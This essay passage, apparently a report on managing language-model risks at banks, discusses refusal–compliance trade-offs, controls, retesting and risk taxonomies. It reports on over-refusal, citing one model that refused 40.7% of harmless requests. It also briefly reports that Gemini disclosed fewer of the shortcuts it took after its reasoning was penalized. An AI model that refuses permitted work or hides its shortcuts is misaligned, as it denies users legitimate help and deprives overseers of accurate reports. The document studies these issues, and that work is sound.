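*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that, across 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation with the rate of complying with harmful ones (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. A bank therefore can't assume that an assistant is safe because it refuses many customer requests. With only 21 models, a true correlation of up to about 0.4 in either direction would be compatible with the measured correlation, so a moderate trade-off between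 refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones remains possible.

Most of these experiments used small open models, since researchers can rarely retrain or edit the leading ones. The best evidence from a recent leading model comes from Gemini, which mentioned fewer of the shortcuts it took after Google accidentally penalized its written reasoning. Stanford HAI notes that no shared framework exists for measuring such trade-offs, so a bank can't look up the side effects of a fix before using it.

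### One control for each risk?

Many organisations would like to assign each risk an owner, a test and a control. Separate tests make sense because the standards differ.

Separate controls make less sense, because a control for one risk can affect another. Letting the scoring software choose the reasons for a refusal prevents both invented reasons and unfaithful explanations. But a stricter toxicity filter may silence customers who write in a dialect, reducing toxicity while increasing bias. Patro and colleagues organise remedies by four qualities a system should have: control, consistency, sound values and truthfulness. None of the nine kinds of technique they review provides all four, so they recommend combining several to suit the application.

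The bank should therefore rerun all its tests whenever it changes the model, the instructions, the documents or the filter, even if the change concerned only one risk. But if it runs 20 independent tests and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm after a harmless change is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The bank should decide beforehand how large a change in a test result matters, and repeat any failed test on new examples before undoing the fix.

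Someone also has to be responsible for the whole system. In the refusal letter example, the credit department might find nothing wrong with the score, and the language model team might find nothing wrong with the facts about the applicant. Neither would notice that the letter gives the wrong reason unless one of them compared the letter with the score.

### Two families, one family or none

The argument for dividing these risks into old and new rests mainly on how unrestricted a system's output is. A bank that has only run scoring systems probably has no test for insults, so the division is a good reminder of what an older checklist lacks. It fails as a classification, because language models can discriminate with a one-word answer, and lack of explainability has both an old part and a new one.

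Viewing all four categories as forms of model error works better for some than for others. Kalai and colleagues support this view for hallucination, which they derive from the same kind of mistake that a classifier makes. Refusing a creditworthy applicant is also an error. But a model can be accurate and still select groups at different rates, or reach the right decision for reasons nobody can discover. Toxicity fits even less well, because a model trained to imitate text that includes abuse makes no error, by that standard, when it sometimes writes abuse. To call all of these errors, we would have to say what the correct output was in each case, and that would again require the four standards in the table.

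Others would drop the families and start from how a system is used. The OCC and the EU's AI Act do this to some extent, as do Piorkowski and colleagues with their questionnaires. Patro and colleagues come close to this position, despite their argument about output freedom, because they think a system's requirements should come from its application. Shanklin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about explanations. Starting from use works well for setting priorities.

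Assessing risks separately for each use works less well for developers, who have to test a model before they know everything it will do, and for buyers, who need some way to compare models. Some checks are also the same across uses. A false statement about a loan and one about a drug dose differ greatly in the harm they do, but someone has to check both against a reliable source. It is probably best to decide which risks matter and how much error is acceptable based on the use, and to keep the four categories as a guide to what each output should be checked against.
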